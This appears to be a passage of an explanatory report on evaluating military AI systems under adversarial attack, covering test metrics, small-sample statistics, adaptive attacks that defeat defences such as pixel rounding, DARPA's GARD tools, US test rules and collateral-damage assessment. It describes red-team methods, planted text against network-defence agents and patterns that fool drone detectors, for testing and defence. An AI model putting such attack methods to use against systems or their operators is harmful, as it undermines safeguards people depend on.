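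As of early December 2026, no public test appears to show how often planted text or disguised traffic misleads the Army's agents. A useful test would run the same intrusion with and without the deception, and count the attacks the agent ignored and the harmful actions it took. Griffin's requirements address harmful actions better than ignored attacks. They include a complete record of every action, a switch that stops pending actions within seconds and a way to undo commands. These would help an administrator reconnect a server that an agent wrongly cut off, but not reverse a data theft that the agent let pass.

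## How analysts judge the effect of an attack

Analysts can measure an attack's effect on a model, on the system that uses it, or on the mission. Most published results concern the model, because researchers can measure its performance on stored images or recorded traffic. Commanders care about the effect on the mission, which may be small even when an attack greatly lowers the model's scores.

| | Surveillance drone | Ground vehicle | Network defence |
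|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mean average precision, attack success rate | Error in estimated distance | Share of hostile flows detected |
| System | Time the drone keeps track of a target | Speed, distance from the planned path | Hostile flows that analysts examine |
| Mission | Target found in time | Vehicle reaches its goal | Intruder stopped before stealing data |

### From the model to the mission

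*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a red-team procedure from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, that follows an attack through all three levels. The team first works out how the model contributes to the system's purpose. It then carries out attacks, records their effects on the model and everything downstream, and judges how far they hinder that purpose. Smith and colleagues want the team to be independent of the developers so that its members can report bad news without fearing for their careers.

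The procedure also covers sabotage that a test of the model alone would miss. For example, an intruder could raise the confidence threshold for reporting a target, which may be a number in a configuration file. The model's outputs would stay the same, but the operator would see fewer targets.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes system-theoretic process analysis, which testers can use to trace how one error could endanger a mission. They list the losses they want to prevent and diagram who or what controls each part of the system. Next, they look for commands that would be dangerous if the system gave them, left them out, mistimed them or kept them up for too long or too briefly. Finally, they ask what could cause each of these errors.

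One team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight test. The team found 50 more safety-critical problems, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. That case was about safety, not attacks, and the method doesn't estimate how likely a failure is.

### Twenty frames of one vehicle

Suppose a drone films a vehicle in 20 frames. The model normally has a 90% chance of detecting the vehicle in each frame, and an attack reduces this to 20%. Whether the system still reports the vehicle depends on how many detections it requires and how the errors in different frames are related.

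If the errors are independent and one detection is enough, the chance of a report is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%. The attack therefore lowers the model's detection rate by 70 percentage points but the system's chance of making a report by only about one. The table shows how much the result changes under other assumptions.

| Detections required | Errors | Chance of a report under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One | Independent in every frame | 98.8% |
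| One | Shared within each group of five frames | 59.0% |
| One | The same in all 20 frames | 20.0% |
| Five | Independent in every frame | 37.0% |

The model performs equally badly in every row. The assumption that errors are independent is unrealistic, as it is in RAND's frame-by-frame calculation, and many systems require several detections to avoid false alarms. Testers can fly complete passes and measure the share in which the system reports the vehicle, so they don't have to guess how the errors are related.

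The mission can still fail after a report. If operators act in time on 70% of reports, even the best case in the table leads to timely action only 69% of the time.

An average over all frames also does not show when errors happen, and a few errors at a critical moment can do more harm than many at other times. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (2025) therefore studies attacks timed to do the most damage to an agent that learned by trial and error.

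### How much twenty runs can show

Tests of whole systems are expensive, so they usually involve few runs. Suppose a vehicle completes 18 of 20 runs without an attack and 11 of 20 under attack. Its success rate drops by 35 percentage points, from 90% to 55%. The standard error, which measures how much chance alone would typically shift that difference, is

√(0.90 × 0.10/20 + 0.55 × 0.45/20) ≈ 0.13

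or 13 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, from roughly 10 to 60 points. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true drop. The attack probably does some harm, but these runs can't show whether it is a nuisance or a disaster.

The formula is only approximate with so few runs, and Newcombe's method, which is more reliable here, gives 7 to 57 points. Testers need four times as many runs to halve the width of the interval. With 80 runs in each condition and the same success rates, the interval would be about 22 to 48 points.

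Showing that an attack's design matters takes even more runs. In some robot-arm tests, random patterns used as a control caused much of the damage. Suppose the vehicle is also tested with a random pattern and completes 15 of 20 runs. The designed pattern then lowers the completion rate by a further 20 points, but the interval for that difference extends from −9 to 49 points, so the design may add nothing.

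Counting video frames as separate trials makes a result look far more precise than it is. If each of the 20 runs contains 300 frames, there are 6,000 frames per condition. Treating them as independent would shrink the interval around a 35-point drop to about 1.5 points on either side. A common correction is

effective number of frames = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number per run and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same run. With a correlation of 0.5, the 6,000 frames are worth only about 40 independent ones. When testers don't know the correlation, the safest course is to count each run as one trial.

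Even a large trial measures only the version of the system that the testers used. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that results are hard to generalise because models react to small changes in input and developers change the systems quickly. Training the same design twice on the same data can also produce different models, so test results for one may not apply to the other.

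### Why a defence must face an attacker who knows it

A defence can stop every known attack without making the model any harder to fool. Suppose a defender rounds each pixel's value to the nearest tenth before the model receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A standard gradient attack then has no information about which way to change the pixels, and the model seems immune.

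The rounding stops the standard attack but gives no real protection, because an attacker who knows about it can ignore it when computing the gradient. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01, changing each pixel by 0.02 shifted the score by 2.0. With rounding, if the pixel values are evenly spread, only about 2,000 pixels are close enough to a boundary to change. Each of those changes by 0.1, so the score still shifts by 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 2.0.

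Testers should show the defence to the attacking team and give the team time to design a new attack. The PercepGuard defence, for example, looked far more effective against the umbrella attack on tracking drones before Xie and colleagues redesigned the pattern to evade it. Testers can withhold anything the defender could easily change in the field, such as random numbers that the software generates for each image.

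The difference can decide whether a defence is worth having. The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) compares what a defence costs when there is no attack with what it gains during one. Rearranged, its rule is that the defence pays if

q > cost / (cost + benefit)

where q is the share of inputs that an attacker manipulates. If a defence costs 4 points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains 40 on attacked ones, it pays once attackers manipulate more than 9% of inputs. If it gains only 5 points against an informed attacker, the threshold rises to 44%. The rule works best with a measure of the mission's success, since a point of accuracy may matter much more during an attack than on a quiet day.

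The institute also defines robustness as performance under attack divided by performance without one, the same ratio that appears in SABER's score. The ratio doesn't show how well a system performed before the attack, so a detector that falls from 90% to 45% has the same robustness as one that falls from 10% to 5%, although the second was nearly useless to begin with.

### GARD and its test tools

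DARPA created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences against broad classes of attack. According to DARPA (2019), researchers had until then designed defences against specific attacks chosen in advance. DARPA also wanted more realistic tests, because the usual measures of robustness were often too simple to be relevant to security.

DARPA's *GARD* lists four public resources from the programme:

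- Armory is a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in a chosen scenario. According to DARPA (2021), researchers can also alter the scenario to check whether the results hold.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defences. It began outside GARD and supplies the attacks that Armory uses.
- APRICOT is a collection of images of printed adversarial patches in real scenes, for testing object detectors.
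- A Google Research collection contains practice defences, each based on a common idea, for researchers to study.

Executive Gov (2021) reported that the programme's manager wanted researchers to learn how their ideas really work and to avoid common mistakes. According to MeriTalk, he pointed to cryptography, which experts have improved by letting others try to break it.

These tools make tests easier to repeat and compare, but the patches in a fixed collection can't adapt to a new defence, so someone who knows the defence still has to design attacks against it. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) also criticises tools such as ART for testing models in isolation, without accounting for how the rest of the system behaves or whether a particular attacker could carry out the attack.

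One software tool ranks the risks to a system by combining a questionnaire about it with attack success rates from the research literature. Its developers report that its results agreed closely with experts' judgements on six applications. But many published success rates come from digital attacks on undefended models, so the rankings may overstate what an attacker could achieve in the field.

GARD was due to end in fiscal 2024. That year, Matt Turek of DARPA said it had built state-of-the-art defences and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). He cited no test results, so the defences are less well documented than the tools.

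### What US test rules require

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), tests of a model on its own may include its performance under attack. Evaluators must also test the model together with the rest of the system and its users, and examine the consequences of errors. They keep a separate set of test data, including unfamiliar examples, that the developers never see.

Live-fire testing, which assesses a system's lethality and its ability to survive enemy action, must include poisoning, evasion and extraction attacks, as well as queries designed to draw information from the model. The National Academies also recommend adding attacks on the AI itself to ordinary cybersecurity tests. They consider break-ins through the computer system the most likely risk.

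The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, so it excludes agents that learn by trial and error and those built on language models. The agents the US Army wants for network defence are probably among them. NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. The taxonomy gives testers a common vocabulary but doesn't set a standard for passing a test.

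The amount of evidence required also varies within the US military. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026) writes that each service decides for itself how many trials a robustness test needs, which statistical methods are valid and which attacks to include. One service therefore does not have to accept another's results, even for a similar system.

Analysts also have little time to design new attacks on a model, let alone run each one 80 times. A January 2026 memorandum calls for the military to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of release, whereas the services' approval processes routinely take three to six months. Congress has ordered a joint team to develop a common assessment framework that includes testing procedures, which could at least keep the services from repeating each other's work.

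### Judging an attack from outside

An armed force that attacks an enemy's model usually can't see the model's outputs, so it must judge the result from what the enemy does. The signs of success depend on the attacker's aim. Bastian distinguishes attacks that degrade, deny, deceive or manipulate an AI system. A degraded system might react late, for example, and a deceived one might strike a decoy, though such signs can also have other causes.

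| Sign | Other possible causes |
|---|---|
| A drone passes a vehicle without attacking | Haze, jamming, a faulty camera, or an operator who preferred another target |
| A drone strikes a decoy | The decoy fooled a human operator |
| An autonomous vehicle slows down or stops | Rough ground, a breakdown or new orders |
| Nobody reacts to disguised network traffic | Analysts are overworked, or are watching the intruder in secret |
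| The enemy puts human operators back in control | A routine update, or a fault unrelated to the attack |

A sign is useful evidence only if it is much more likely when the attack works than when it doesn't. Suppose drones pass 30% of ordinary trucks without attacking and would pass 70% of trucks with an effective pattern. An analyst who first gives the pattern a 50% chance of being effective should raise that to 70% after one drone passes a patterned truck:

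0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70

Suppose jamming already makes drones pass 60% of ordinary trucks, and an effective pattern would raise this to 75%. If an analyst starts with a 50% estimate that the pattern works, seeing a drone pass one truck with the pattern raises that estimate only to 56%.

An analyst would learn more from a comparison. A commander could choose at random which trucks get the pattern, send both groups along the same roads at the same times, and compare how often drones attack them. The drivers should not know which pattern is meant to work, or they might take more risks with it. Such a trial would have the same problem of small numbers as any other, and the enemy could retrain its model halfway through.

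The enemy may also deceive the attacker. If it discovers that a pattern fools its software, it can fix the software but still let a few patterned trucks pass, so that the attacker keeps relying on the pattern. Evidence from inside the system is harder to fake. A captured drone might contain video and a record of what its model detected, and intercepted messages might show operators complaining about missed targets.

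People who carry out an attack may be too ready to believe that it worked. War on the Rocks' *Measuring War* makes this point about attempts to influence human opponents, and recommends that the people who assess an action be separate from those who carry it out and report to different superiors. Another article in War on the Rocks describes how assessors replace a complicated enemy with a simple stereotype because the stereotype's reactions are easier to judge. An attacker makes a similar mistake by testing a pattern on a stand-in model and assuming that it affects the enemy's model just as much.

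### Harm to civilians

An attack on an AI system can also harm civilians. A drone that no longer recognises a truck may hit a house, and malware aimed at a military computer may disable a hospital that uses the same servers. Countermeasures against enemy technology are generally lawful ruses of war, according to *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, but the side they deceive must still distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions.

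*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) proposes a way to assess collateral damage before an attack on an enemy's AI system. The paper uses the term in its legal sense, meaning unintended harm to civilians or their property during an attack on a lawful target. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The model covers cyber, electronic and physical attacks, so its scope is much broader than adversarial examples.

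The model is an ontology, a structured description of concepts and their relationships that software can use to draw conclusions. Its upper layer has four categories, and a lower layer divides each into more specific ones.

| Category | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Target AI system | Type of AI, data, rules, accuracy, degree of autonomy |
| Military operation | Context, rules of engagement, method of assessment |
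| Engagement | Type of attack and the weakness it exploits |
| Effect | Military advantage, harm to civilians, ways to reduce the harm |

Maathuis and Cools describe the expected harm by its duration, geographical spread, type, severity and likelihood. Duration can be short, medium or long term, and the spread can range from one data centre to networks in several countries. The types include interrupted services, corrupted data and physical destruction. Severity ranges from negligible to fatal or catastrophic, and they express likelihood as a probability.

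Two published rules turn these descriptions into warnings. One flags a risk if the target's data quality scores at most 0.5 and the attack would cause collateral damage. The other calls for measures to reduce the harm if its probability is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe".

The researchers tested the model on a single invented case, in which a state plans to use malware against an enemy's AI decision-support system that shares computers with civilian emergency services. The system's data quality is 0.45, partly because the enemy has not clearly separated military from civilian data. The probability of collateral damage is 0.81 and its severity is "severe", so both rules apply. The software alerts the decision-maker and suggests a measure such as delaying the malware until someone can disconnect the civilian systems.

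This example shows that the rules work as written and that a reviewer can trace which values triggered the warning, but not that the model can predict harm. Maathuis and Cools supplied the 0.45 and 0.81 themselves, and estimating those numbers would be the hardest part in a real operation. The data-quality rule also applies only when someone has already recorded that the attack would cause collateral damage, so it can't reveal harm that nobody foresaw.

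The fixed thresholds can also lead analysts to prioritize the wrong attack. An 80% chance of severe harm to 10 people triggers the call for mitigation, but a 50% chance of severe harm to 1,000 people does not, even though the expected number of victims is 8 in the first case and 500 in the second. The law requires weighing the harm against the military advantage, which neither rule does. A stronger evaluation would apply the model to past attacks for which investigators have documented the effects on civilians, using only what the planners knew beforehand.
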